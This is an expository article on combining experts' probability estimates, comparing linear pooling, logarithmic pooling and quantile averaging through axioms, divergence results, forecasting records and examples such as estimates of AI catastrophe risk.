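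According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), the logarithmic pool with weights summing to one is the only externally Bayesian rule in which the pooled value for each outcome depends only on that outcome and the experts' probabilities for it. The formula may also include a fixed factor for each outcome, but unanimity rules this out. Dietrich and List note that other rules are also externally Bayesian if the weights may vary with the experts' opinions. They consider the extra conditions that exclude such rules technical and not compelling in themselves.

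The linear pool's failure may also be less serious than it looks. Before the warning appeared, the pessimist thought it about twice as likely as the optimist did, so its appearance counts in the pessimist's favour. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a 1968 theorem by Howard Raiffa, under which the linear pool becomes consistent if the analyst multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the evidence, then rescales the weights. Here the pessimist's weight rises from 50% to 66%, and updating before pooling also gives 33.7%. However, an analyst who surveys a panel every year and always uses equal weights does not make this correction.

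### Keeping independent events independent

Models with several steps often multiply the probabilities of separate failures. Suppose one expert thinks each of two safeguards has a 1% chance of failing, another thinks each has a 10% chance, and both consider the failures independent. The linear pool gives each safeguard a 5.5% chance of failing and a double failure a 0.505% chance. If the pooled failures were independent, the chance of a double failure would be 5.5% squared, or 0.30%, so the linear pool does not preserve the independence both experts assumed. The logarithmic pool, taken over the four combinations of failure and success, does preserve it, giving 3.24% for each failure and 3.24% squared, or 0.105%, for both.

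This advantage is limited. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, show that when the experts agree that two events are independent and that a third depends on both, the logarithmic pool generally makes the first two dependent. They also cite a proof by Genest and Carl Wagner about all rules in which the ratio of two outcomes' pooled probabilities depends only on the experts' probabilities for those two outcomes. It shows that with five or more outcomes, such a rule can preserve all the independence that the experts agree on only by copying one expert.

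Elkin and Pettigrew regard this failure as serious, because a group that bets on its pooled probabilities may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But the dependence in the linear pool has a sensible interpretation, because if one safeguard fails, that is evidence for the expert who said 10%, so the other safeguard looks less reliable too. Evans and Guo also defend the linear pool here, arguing in *Combining Evidence* (2022) that it still handles evidence appropriately. Dietrich and List would require a rule to preserve independence only where the independence reflects how the events are caused, not where it is accidental.

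### Why no rule meets every requirement

For three or more outcomes, no rule that accepts every possible combination of expert opinions can meet all four of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if all the experts give the same distribution, so does the pool.
- Marginalisation: merging outcomes before or after pooling gives the same answer.
- External Bayesianity: updating on shared evidence before or after pooling gives the same answer.
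- No dictatorship: the result is not always the opinion of one particular expert.

Genest published a version of this conflict in 1984. Elkin and Pettigrew derive it from two earlier theorems. The first is that only linear pools satisfy both unanimity and marginalisation. The second, by Madansky, is that for two experts and a given piece of evidence, a linear pool is consistent only if one expert has all the weight, the experts agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on the probability of the event given the evidence. A rule that must work for any opinions cannot rely on such agreement, so it must give one expert all the weight.

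A single yes-or-no question has no outcomes to merge, and the logarithmic pool then meets all four conditions as long as no expert gives a probability of zero or 100%. The conflict appears only when the analyst divides the risk into kinds or levels of severity.

A dictator is sometimes acceptable. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an intelligence agency whose head has read every report, while each officer has read only some. If the head and the officers all started from the same probabilities, the group loses nothing by adopting the head's opinion. Few risk panels have a member who has seen all the evidence, so in practice an analyst has to give up either marginalisation or external Bayesianity.

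### What each rule minimises

Instead of listing axioms, an analyst can look for the distribution that is closest to the experts' distributions overall. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{j}P(j)\,\ln\frac{P(j)}{Q(j)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it depends on their order. If $P$ gives a disaster 1% and $Q$ gives it 0.01%, the divergence is 0.036, but swapping them gives 0.0095. The divergence is larger when $Q$ understates the probability of a disaster than when it overstates it by the same factor.

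*A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* shows that each rule is optimal for one of the two orders. If $q$ is the aggregate we are looking for, the average divergences are

$$\sum_i w_i D(p_i\,\|\,q)=D(p_{\text{lin}}\,\|\,q)+\text{constant}$$

$$\sum_i w_i D(q\,\|\,p_i)=D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{log}})+\text{constant}$$

The constants do not depend on $q$, so the first sum is smallest when $q$ is the linear pool and the second when $q$ is the logarithmic pool. The linear pool therefore minimises the average loss from using the aggregate when one of the experts is right, while the logarithmic pool minimises the average loss from using an expert's distribution when the aggregate is right. For a safety decision, minimising the first loss seems more natural if we think that one of the experts is roughly right but don't know which.

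A second characterisation comes from scoring rules, which are formulas for rewarding forecasters once the outcome is known. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the highest expected reward for stating the probabilities they actually believe. If outcome $j$ happens, the quadratic score is $2p(j)-\sum_k p(k)^2$ and the logarithmic score is $\ln p(j)$. Suppose a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a probability of 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their quadratic scores are almost the same (-0.960 and -0.996), but their logarithmic scores are -4.6 and -6.9.

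Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match the quadratic score to the linear pool and the logarithmic score to the logarithmic pool. They imagine a contractor who earns a score for a forecast and hires experts, paying each one their score times their weight. The matching pool maximizes the contractor's worst-case profit, and the profit is the same whichever outcome occurs. With the two catastrophe experts and three outcomes, the profit is 0.084 under the logarithmic score and 0.005 under the quadratic score.

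The result concerns the contractor's worst case, so it does not show that everyone facing a logarithmic score should use the logarithmic pool. A forecaster who thinks each expert has a 50% chance of being right believes the probability given by the linear pool, and any proper score gives that forecaster the highest expected reward for reporting it. Forecasting records can show how the two pools score in practice, but the mathematical match between the logarithmic score and the logarithmic pool does not alone settle which pool is more accurate.

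### Must a panel be consistent like a person?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022), a study that combined eight experts' judgments about US steel flows, describes a more basic objection. The statistician Dennis Lindley, and later Genest and Zidek, argued that an aggregate need not behave like an individual's belief, because it isn't one. A panel that fills in one questionnaire and then disbands never updates its collective opinion, so it may not matter how that opinion would respond to new evidence.

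One reply is that some groups, such as Elkin and Pettigrew's company board, do act and learn as a unit. Dietrich mentions groups that compete in markets or conduct international relations, but also asks whether a rational group agent could emerge from members with conflicting attitudes. Another reply is that the person who uses the aggregate needs consistent probabilities even if the panel doesn't. A regulator who adopts a pooled accident frequency and revises it after ten years without an accident should care whether updating the experts' estimates first and then pooling them would give the same result.

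The objection is weakest against marginalisation, because the problem with merging outcomes can arise within a single report, before anyone learns or does anything. An analyst who can choose between 2%, 10% and 36% by changing the list of outcomes has too much control over the result, whether or not the panel counts as an agent.

### Treating the experts' statements as data

If the decision-maker is the one who must be consistent, the decision-maker can apply Bayes' rule to what the experts say. Lindley preferred an approach of this kind. Lindley's *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* criticised an axiom proposed by Peter Morris, because it led to a conflict between discrete and continuous cases that disappears in a coherent approach. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* reviews this approach, known as supra-Bayesian pooling. Pennock and Wellman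 give the formula for each outcome $\omega$, where $P(\omega)$ is the decision-maker's own prior probability:

$$P(\omega \mid p_1,\dots,p_n)\;\propto\;P(p_1,\dots,p_n \mid \omega)\,P(\omega)$$

Suppose a decision-maker starts with a 1% probability of a disaster, and an expert says 0.01%. The decision-maker thinks this expert would give such a low figure 90% of the time if no disaster were coming and 30% of the time if one were. Hearing the figure therefore divides the decision-maker's odds of disaster by three, which lowers the probability to 0.34%, still far above the expert's figure. If a second expert with the same record and separate evidence also says 0.01%, the probability falls to 0.11%. If the second expert only repeats the first, it stays at 0.34%.

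The result can also be more extreme than any expert's opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident in a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident in it. The linear pool would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but the colleague's agreement seems like a reason to raise it. This reasoning applies only if the colleague reached the judgment at least partly independently.

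A pooling formula sometimes gives the Bayesian answer without these calculations. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, two people start with the same probabilities for two coin tosses. One then sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. Logarithmic pooling over the four possible sequences correctly gives heads-then-tails a probability of 100%, while linear pooling gives it a third. But people who can state their probabilities for every sequence could more easily say what they saw.

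In another of their examples, the two share a uniform prior over the coin's bias, then one sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Logarithmic pooling of their opinions about the bias gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but only half the amount of evidence.

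To use the full Bayesian method with a panel of 12, the decision-maker must estimate how likely each combination of 12 answers would be under every outcome, accounting for how far the experts rely on the same sources. Dietrich and List doubt that a group could find such a model or agree on it. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no record of what experts said beforehand, so the decision-maker would also have to supply these probabilities by judgment.

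## Which rule has forecast better?

On yes-or-no questions, the logarithmic pool has usually scored slightly better than the linear pool, mainly because averaged probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. For quantities, most studies compare the linear pool with quantile averaging instead, and which method does better depends on how overconfident the experts are. Nearly all of this evidence comes from fairly common events. To test the rules on risks of around 1 in 1,000, researchers would need thousands of resolved questions.

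### Yes-or-no questions

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Their formula averages the experts' log-odds and multiplies the result by a constant $a$:

$$\ell(p) = \frac{a}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(p_i)$$

The formula is the equal-weight logarithmic pool when $a$ is 1, and it extremises, pushing the result away from 50%, when $a$ is above 1. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, which summarises the study, the formula had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and a recalibrated linear pool. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better.

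The study is weaker evidence than one might expect from its 1,300 experts, because there were only 69 outcomes to score. Satopää and colleagues also fitted $a$ to those data, and could only place its best value between 1.161 and 3.921. For a rare event with a pooled probability of 1%, the lower value gives about 1 in 210 and the upper value about 1 in 67 million.

Jaime Sevilla ran a larger test on 899 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The table shows the results with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. Log loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better too.

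| Rule | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Linear pool, extremised by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremised by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremised away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Always saying 36% | 0.230 | 0.652 |

The logarithmic pool forecast slightly better than the linear pool. Its log loss matches that of a forecaster who always gave 69% to the outcome that happened, compared with 68% for the linear pool. Giving recent forecasts more weight made about twice as much difference as changing the rule. Without that weighting, the linear pool's log loss was 0.439.

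Extremising both rules also removes most of the logarithmic pool's advantage, shrinking the gap in log loss from 0.022 to 0.005. This suggests that the logarithmic pool did better largely because its figures are more extreme, which helped because this crowd was cautious. Metaculus users also tended to overestimate the probability of the events they were asked about. On an earlier set of 847 questions, the raw geometric mean of the probabilities, which is never higher than the logarithmic pool, scored slightly better still. A rule that gives lower figures would have been at a disadvantage with a crowd that underestimated risks.

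The amount of extremising matters too. On the same 847 questions, a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the logarithmic pool's Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115. But it worsened the pool's log loss, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, from 0.370 to 0.386.

Sevilla chose the factors of 1.55 and 1.60 after seeing the outcomes. The best-scoring rule in the table has a more principled basis. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) looks for a rule that does well even when an adversary decides what each expert knows. It shows that no useful guarantee is possible in general, but one is if, roughly, each additional expert adds less information than the one before. The resulting factor approaches 1.73 for large panels and pushes the aggregate away from a starting estimate instead of 50%. The paper's analysis covers estimates of quantities, and Sevilla extended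 it to log-odds. The starting estimate of 36% was the share of these questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known exactly in advance. With a starting estimate of 50%, the log loss was 0.351, about the same as with the fitted factor.

Extremising helped less on later questions. A correction fitted to past forecasters can become outdated as they improve, and by Metaculus's measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards. When a commenter on Sevilla's work chose the extremising factor using only the previous 100 questions, the extremised pool was almost indistinguishable from the plain one over the latest 200 or so questions. Metaculus's more complex aggregate, which had once beaten all the simple rules, had also begun to do worse.

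Comparing the rules also requires questions on which they give different answers. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, and the linear and logarithmic pools did about equally well. The individual probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%, and the two rules usually give similar answers in that range.

### Why averaged probabilities are too cautious

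Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2010 that a linear pool of calibrated probability forecasts is underconfident when the forecasts differ. Their later *Combining Predictive Distributions* extends the analysis to quantities. The proof for a yes-or-no event takes a few lines.

Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $E$ stand for the average over many questions. If expert $i$ is calibrated, the event happens in a fraction $p_i$ of the cases where the expert says $p_i$, so $E[p_iY]=E[p_i^2]$. For the linear pool $p=\sum_i w_ip_i$, it follows that

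$$E[pY]=\sum_i w_iE[p_i^2]=E[p^2]+\sum_i w_iE[(p_i-p)^2]$$

The last term measures how far the experts are from the pool, so it is zero only if they always agree. It would have to be zero for the pool to be calibrated too, because then $E[pY]$ would equal $E[p^2]$. If the experts ever disagree, $E[pY]$ exceeds $E[p^2]$, which means that when the pool rises by one percentage point, the frequency of the event rises by more than one point on average.

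Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each see a separate warning sign that is right 80% of the time. Each says 80% or 20% and is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, the linear and logarithmic pools are both 80%, but the event happens in $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or 94%, of such cases.

Recalibration repairs this by passing the pooled probability through a curve fitted to past results. Ranjan and Gneiting use the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters. With both set to 3, the curve is

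$$g(p)=10p^3-15p^4+6p^5$$

This correction leaves 50% unchanged and raises 80% to 94%, almost exactly the right answer, as does doubling the log-odds. But if both forecasters had seen the same warning sign, 80% would have been correct and either correction would have made the forecast worse. The right correction therefore depends on how much of their evidence the experts share. An analyst can estimate this from a long record of similar questions, but not from a single panel's answers about an unprecedented event.

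Random error is another reason to be cautious about the linear pool. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that probabilities near 0 or 1 have little room to become more extreme, so errors tend to push their average towards 50%. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 1%, but one expert's odds are ten times too high and another's are ten times too low. They report 9.2% and 0.1%. The linear pool is 4.6%, while the logarithmic pool is 1%. The paper notes that the median avoids this effect and that averaging the log-odds arguably does too. This favours the logarithmic pool if the experts' errors are symmetric on the log-odds scale, but there is little direct evidence that they are for very rare events.

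### Panels that estimate quantities

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts estimated 580 quantities from their own fields. The experts gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each quantity. The true values were already known to the analysts or became known later. An earlier draft, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), lists the subjects, which include volcanoes, air traffic controllers' errors, Asian carp in Lake Erie and antibiotic resistance.

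The analysis compares linear pools with averages of the experts' medians, which is quantile averaging at the 50th percentile. For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their linear pool was close to 200, whether the weights were equal or based on performance.

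Over 570 predictions, averaging the medians typically gave 1.46 times the error of the equal-weight linear pool's median and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median. Cooke and colleagues describe these ratios as improvements of 46% and 65%, but they correspond to reductions in error of 32% and 39%. The ratios put the equal-weight error only about 13% above the performance-weighted error. Most of the gain came from combining whole distributions, which needs no performance data.

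To test performance weights fairly, analysts must score them on questions not used to set them. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for testing. Cooke and colleagues averaged over all such splits and multiplied a calibration score by a score for how narrow the distributions were. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

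They did so by giving narrower ranges, not by being better calibrated. Calibration scores averaged 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. If a safety decision depends on the upper tail, a narrower distribution that is no better calibrated may be of little use.

The weights can also be unstable. A study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions, and the analysts could set the weights using any of 560 groups of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight with at least one group, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one, depending on the group.

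Even so, differences between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate, however, that luck may explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies, and a panel has no easy way to know whether that is true of its own experts.

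Cooke devised the performance weighting that these studies test, but the data are public, so others can check the results. The comparison also omits the logarithmic pool, which is a larger limitation when choosing between linear and logarithmic pooling.

### Why studies of quantile averaging disagree

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler recommended quantile averaging in 2013, but Cooke and colleagues call it "a very common and rather severe mistake" when the aim is to combine distributions. In their example, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and overlaps neither.

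Whether this is a mistake depends on what the disagreement means. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) explains that the linear pool treats each prediction as a possible future and keeps the differences between them, while quantile averaging treats the predictions as noisy versions of one correct distribution and cancels the differences out. Quantile averaging also preserves the shape of similar distributions, which can improve calibration if that shape is right.

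The experts' confidence can reverse the result. For example, suppose two experts' best guesses are each typically off by 10 units, and their errors are independent. The average of their guesses is then typically off by 7.1 units, so an ideal aggregate centred on that average would have a standard deviation of 7.1 units.

| Standard deviation stated by each expert | Quantile averaging | Linear pool (typical) | Ideal |
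|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (calibrated) | 10 | 12.2 | 7.1 |
| 3 (overconfident) | 3 | 7.7 | 7.1 |

With calibrated experts, the linear pool and quantile averaging both produce distributions that are too wide, but quantile averaging is closer to the ideal. If the experts are overconfident, the linear pool's distribution is nearly the right width, while quantile averaging's is far too narrow. If the distributions are normal, the logarithmic pool gives the same result as quantile averaging in both rows, because the two experts are equally precise.

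The overconfident case fits Cooke's data better. Cooke and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the 530 experts would fail a standard statistical test of calibration. The linear pool's good performance there is therefore unsurprising.

Epidemic forecasting has examples of both cases. In public health "hubs", several teams forecast the same outbreak and the organisers combine their forecasts. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, review the results and find no method that is always best. For short-term forecasts, the linear pool tends to give ranges that are too wide. Organisers used the median of the teams' values at each percentile for short-term COVID-19 forecasts because it has performed about as well as a weighted average and is less sensitive to changes in teams' accuracy. For longer-term COVID-19 predictions,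 where the models were more overconfident, a trimmed linear pool did best. This pattern agrees with the example, but the number of teams also differed, from as few as four for the longer-term predictions to more than 40 for the short-term ones.

Combining forecasts does not guarantee a good forecast. Shandross and colleagues mention that, for West Nile virus in the United States, the historical average number of cases predicted better than most of the models and better than their combination.

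The question is still open in expert elicitation. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) recommend quantile averaging for trials of rare-disease treatments. They call the evidence on whether this performs as well as pooling distributions "mixed", and say an equal-weight linear pool may do better but is harder to carry out.

### How many questions would a rare risk need?

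Suppose one forecaster gives each of many similar events a 1 in 1,000 chance, and another gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance. Over 1,000 such events, the first expects one to happen and the second expects 0.1. Even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none will happen, and then the second gets the better score.

With more questions, we can accept 1 in 1,000 if three or more events happen and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. We need about 6,300 independent questions to keep the chance of wrongly rejecting 1 in 1,000 at 5%, because the expected number of events at that rate must be 6.3. At 1 in 10,000, we would expect 0.63 events, and the chance of seeing three or more would be 2.6%.

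Choosing between the two pools takes fewer questions when the experts disagree strongly. For the earlier pair of experts, who said 1% and 0.01%, the linear pool is 0.505% and the logarithmic pool is 0.100%. If one of these is the true rate, it takes about 1,800 questions with this split to find out which, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Sevilla's 899 questions could not provide such a test because more than a third of the events happened, and the calculation used forecasts in whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so no individual forecast could be as low as 0.1%.

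For some risks, enough cases do accumulate. A fleet of 400 similar reactors produces 6,300 reactor-years in about 16 years, although a shared design flaw would make the cases less independent. For a global catastrophe with one yes-or-no outcome a year, the same number of cases would take 6,300 years.

The choice of score also affects whether such a test shows anything. The table gives the total loss for each forecaster over 1,000 questions.

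| | Forecast of 1 in 1,000 | Forecast of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, one event | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| Log loss, no events | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Brier score, one event | 0.9990 | 0.9998 |
| Brier score, no events | 0.00100 | 0.00001 |

If one event happens, the better forecaster's advantage is 1.4 in log loss but only 0.0008 in the Brier score. On Metaculus, the linear pool's average Brier score per question was 0.122, about 150 times that advantage. In a tournament that mixes rare events with ordinary ones, a tenfold error in a tiny probability therefore has almost no effect on the Brier score. If all the questions are about rare events, the Brier score can still rank the two forecasters, but only over thousands of questions, as with log loss. Counting how often each forecaster was on the right side of 50% would not distinguish them.

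Log loss has the opposite weakness, because a single event can decide the comparison. A forecaster who gives an event a one-in-a-billion chance loses 20.7 if it happens, as much as the linear pool lost on 53 average Metaculus questions. If the forecaster gives it zero chance, the loss is infinite.

For quantities, the calibration score in Cooke's method counts how often the true value falls between an expert's stated percentiles, the highest of which is the 95th. It does not measure how far above the 95th percentile a value falls. Two experts with the same three percentiles get the same calibration score, even if one puts the worst 1 in 1,000 outcome at twice the 95th percentile and the other puts it at 1,000 times that percentile.

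## What does each rule assume about why experts disagree?

The logarithmic pool suits experts who share a model of a risk but have seen different amounts of evidence about it, while the linear pool suits experts who hold rival models, only one of which is right. People who argue over which pool to use for a rare catastrophe often assume different things about the panel. The estimates alone do not show which assumption is true, so an analyst has to find out why the experts disagree.

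### When experts hold different evidence

The logarithmic pool averages the experts' log-odds, a scale on which evidence combines by addition. On this scale, 0.1% and 0.01% are about as far apart as 10% and 1%.

Sevilla, who recommends the logarithmic pool as a default, gives the example of an outsider who says 10% and an insider with privileged information. If the insider says 0.1%, the linear pool is 5.05% and the logarithmic pool is 1.04%. If the insider says 0.01%, the linear pool is still 5.0%, but the logarithmic pool is 0.33%. A critic replied that the example relies on the insider knowing more, which neither rule takes into account, and that an analyst who knows this should give the insider more weight. But extra weight only partly solves the problem. With 90% of the weight on the insider, the linear pool only falls from 1.09% to 1.01% when the insider's estimate falls tenfold.

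Whether a very low estimate reflects strong evidence depends on the probability the expert started from. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with 20 coin tosses. One expert gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. A second gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert must have the surprising evidence, yet the logarithmic pool for that sequence is only 0.03%. Neyman and Roughgarden's argument that a calibrated expert needs strong evidence to say 0.1% works if the expert started near 50%. But for a specific catastrophe that has never happened, a tiny probability may be the starting point.

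The logarithmic pool also assumes that the experts' evidence overlaps. Dietrich and List defend it for panels whose members have the same information but interpret it differently. When each expert holds different evidence, that is a reason to add the evidence up instead of averaging, because averaging undercounts evidence that only one member has seen. Suppose two experts start at 10%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 25%. Together, their evidence supports 50%, but both pools give 25%.

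Even so, the logarithmic pool is closer to Bayesian reasoning than the linear pool is. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) show that when experts start from the same probabilities, the logarithmic pool can, under certain assumptions, match a full Bayesian update on their opinions. The linear pool can do so only in trivial cases.

A reply to the post describes a case where averaging log-odds works well. Evidence about an event arrives over time, and each expert stops following it at a random time. The last expert to stop knows everything the others know, but we can't tell who that is. More extreme estimates tend to come from experts who stopped later, and the logarithmic pool gives those estimates more influence. In simulations it beat the linear pool across a wide range of settings, and its advantage was larger when the evidence was more volatile. But the simulated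 events all started at a probability of 50%, so the design ensured that an extreme estimate was a sign of more evidence.

### When experts hold rival models

If exactly one model is right, the probability of a disaster follows from the ordinary rules of probability:

$$P(\text{disaster})=\sum_i P(\text{model } i \text{ is right})\times P(\text{disaster}\mid \text{model } i)$$

The linear pool assumes that one model is right and we don't know which, so each model's weight is the probability that it is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a panel in which one expert's probabilities are calibrated and use all the available information, the others add nothing, and we can't tell which expert is which even after hearing their answers. If we give equal weight to a model that puts the risk at 10% and one that puts it at one in a billion, the pooled risk is 5%. Changing one in a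 billion to one in a trillion makes almost no difference, and it shouldn't, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the 10% model is right.

The philosopher Toby Ord defended the linear pool with the example of a holiday let. Two surveyors estimate the chance that the building will collapse on a given night. One says 50% and the other says 0.00000000001%, or 1 in 10 trillion. The linear pool is 25%, and the logarithmic pool is about 1 in 3 million. Ord argued that you shouldn't stay there, even though the logarithmic figure sounds safe.

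Ord added that the building's expected life is still very long. It is two nights if the first surveyor is right and 10 trillion if the second is, which averages about 5 trillion. A constant 25% risk would give only four nights. The risk falls over time because each night without a collapse is evidence against the first surveyor. After ten such nights, the chance that the first surveyor is right has fallen from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,025, and the risk for the next night is about 1 in 2,000. A linear pool of yearly catastrophe estimates is likewise a probability for the coming year, so an analyst should not apply it unchanged to every later year.

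Commenters objected that neither surveyor is believable. A building with a 50% chance of collapsing tonight would probably look like a ruin, while the other estimate implies a 99.6% chance of standing for 100 million years. One commenter would ignore both and use the normal collapse rate for rented homes. Another would give a lot of weight to a surveyor willing to bet heavily on the tiny figure. Ord replied that scientific experts often give such figures, because they calculate a probability from a model and report it without allowing for errors in the model. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 100,000, however small the calculated figure.

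Two examples from the replies to *Average probabilities, not log odds* show why the estimates alone cannot determine which rule is better. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets a bargain, while the logarithmic pool is about 1 in 20 million. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same as in the lottery example, but here the linear pool is much closer to the truth.

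Sometimes no average of the experts' estimates gives the right probability. In another of Ord's examples, three players each receive one card from a Jack, a Queen and a King, and the highest card wins. The first two players each look at their own card and give the third a 50% chance of winning. A player holding the King would have given 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win.

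### Sevilla's flowchart and AI catastrophe

After this debate, Sevilla drew up a flowchart as a best guess about when to use each rule. In it, Sevilla recommends the logarithmic pool for all-things-considered views, in which experts have already allowed for the chance that their own model is wrong, and the linear pool for estimates that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. Sevilla's example of the latter is a pair of forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one assuming it will come from methods like those behind today's language models and the other assuming it will come from emulated minds. If the panel includes badly calibrated outliers, Sevilla recommends leaving them out or, failing that, using a rule such as the median.

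A reader asked Sevilla about extinction risk estimates that came from fitting different distributions to the same data and differed by many orders of magnitude. Sevilla favoured the linear pool in this case because most of the uncertainty came from the possibility of a heavy tail.

Experts who state an overall probability of AI catastrophe appear to be giving all-things-considered views, which would favour the logarithmic pool. The lowest estimates, however, probably describe only the expert's own model. Suppose one expert says 0.01%, and a colleague's model implies a risk of 10%. If the first expert gave the colleague's model even a 1% chance of being right, that model alone would contribute 0.1% to the overall estimate, ten times the stated figure. For 0.01% to be an all-things-considered view, the expert must give the colleague's model no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance. Few people could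 justify such confidence about a technology with so little history.

AI experts also disagree about how to interpret evidence that most of them have seen, such as whether a system's good behaviour in tests shows that it will behave well when it is more capable. This disagreement seems to come more from different models than from different information, although employees of AI companies may know of results that outsiders don't. A panel can contain both kinds of disagreement. Suppose three worried experts say 5%, 10% and 20%, and three unworried ones say 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. If the members of each camp share a model, an analyst could pool the estimates logarithmically within each camp, then pool the two results linearly.

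| Method | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool of all six | 0.34% |
| Logarithmic within camps, linear between them, equal weights | 5.1% |
| The same, with a 10% weight on the worried camp | 1.0% |
| Linear pool of all six | 5.9% |

The rule used to pool estimates within each camp makes little difference here, but the rule used to combine the camps changes the result about fifteenfold. The result also depends on the camps' weights, which should reflect how likely each camp's model is to be right. That may have little to do with how many panel members belong to each camp.

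### What to believe and what to do

Wanting to minimise expected loss might seem reason enough for a regulator to use the linear pool. Ord noticed a preference for it mainly when imagining the probability being used to calculate expected value. In Ord's example, you choose between a certain payoff of 10 and a chance of winning 500, which one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The gamble is worth 25 under the linear pool and 5 under the logarithmic pool. If the second expert says one in a billion instead, the certain payoff is better under the logarithmic pool even if the prize is 1,000 times larger, which Ord thought absurd.

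But the wish to minimise expected loss does not by itself tell the regulator what to believe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $L$, and the regulator gives expert $i$'s model a probability $w_i$ of being right. The expected loss is

$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,L = p_{\text{lin}}\,L$$

The linear pool appears here because the regulator treats the experts as rival models. A regulator who thinks the logarithmic pool reflects the evidence better should multiply $L$ by the logarithmic pool's probability instead. Sevilla similarly argued that the best estimate of a probability does not depend on how someone will use it.

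A regulator minimising expected loss should use a higher figure than the logarithmic pool gives when the pool is only a rough estimate of the right odds. Suppose the pool gives 0.1%, and the regulator thinks its odds are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The right probability is then about 0.01% or 1%, and the regulator should use their average, about 0.5%. The gap between the pool and this average shrinks as more experts with independent errors join the panel.

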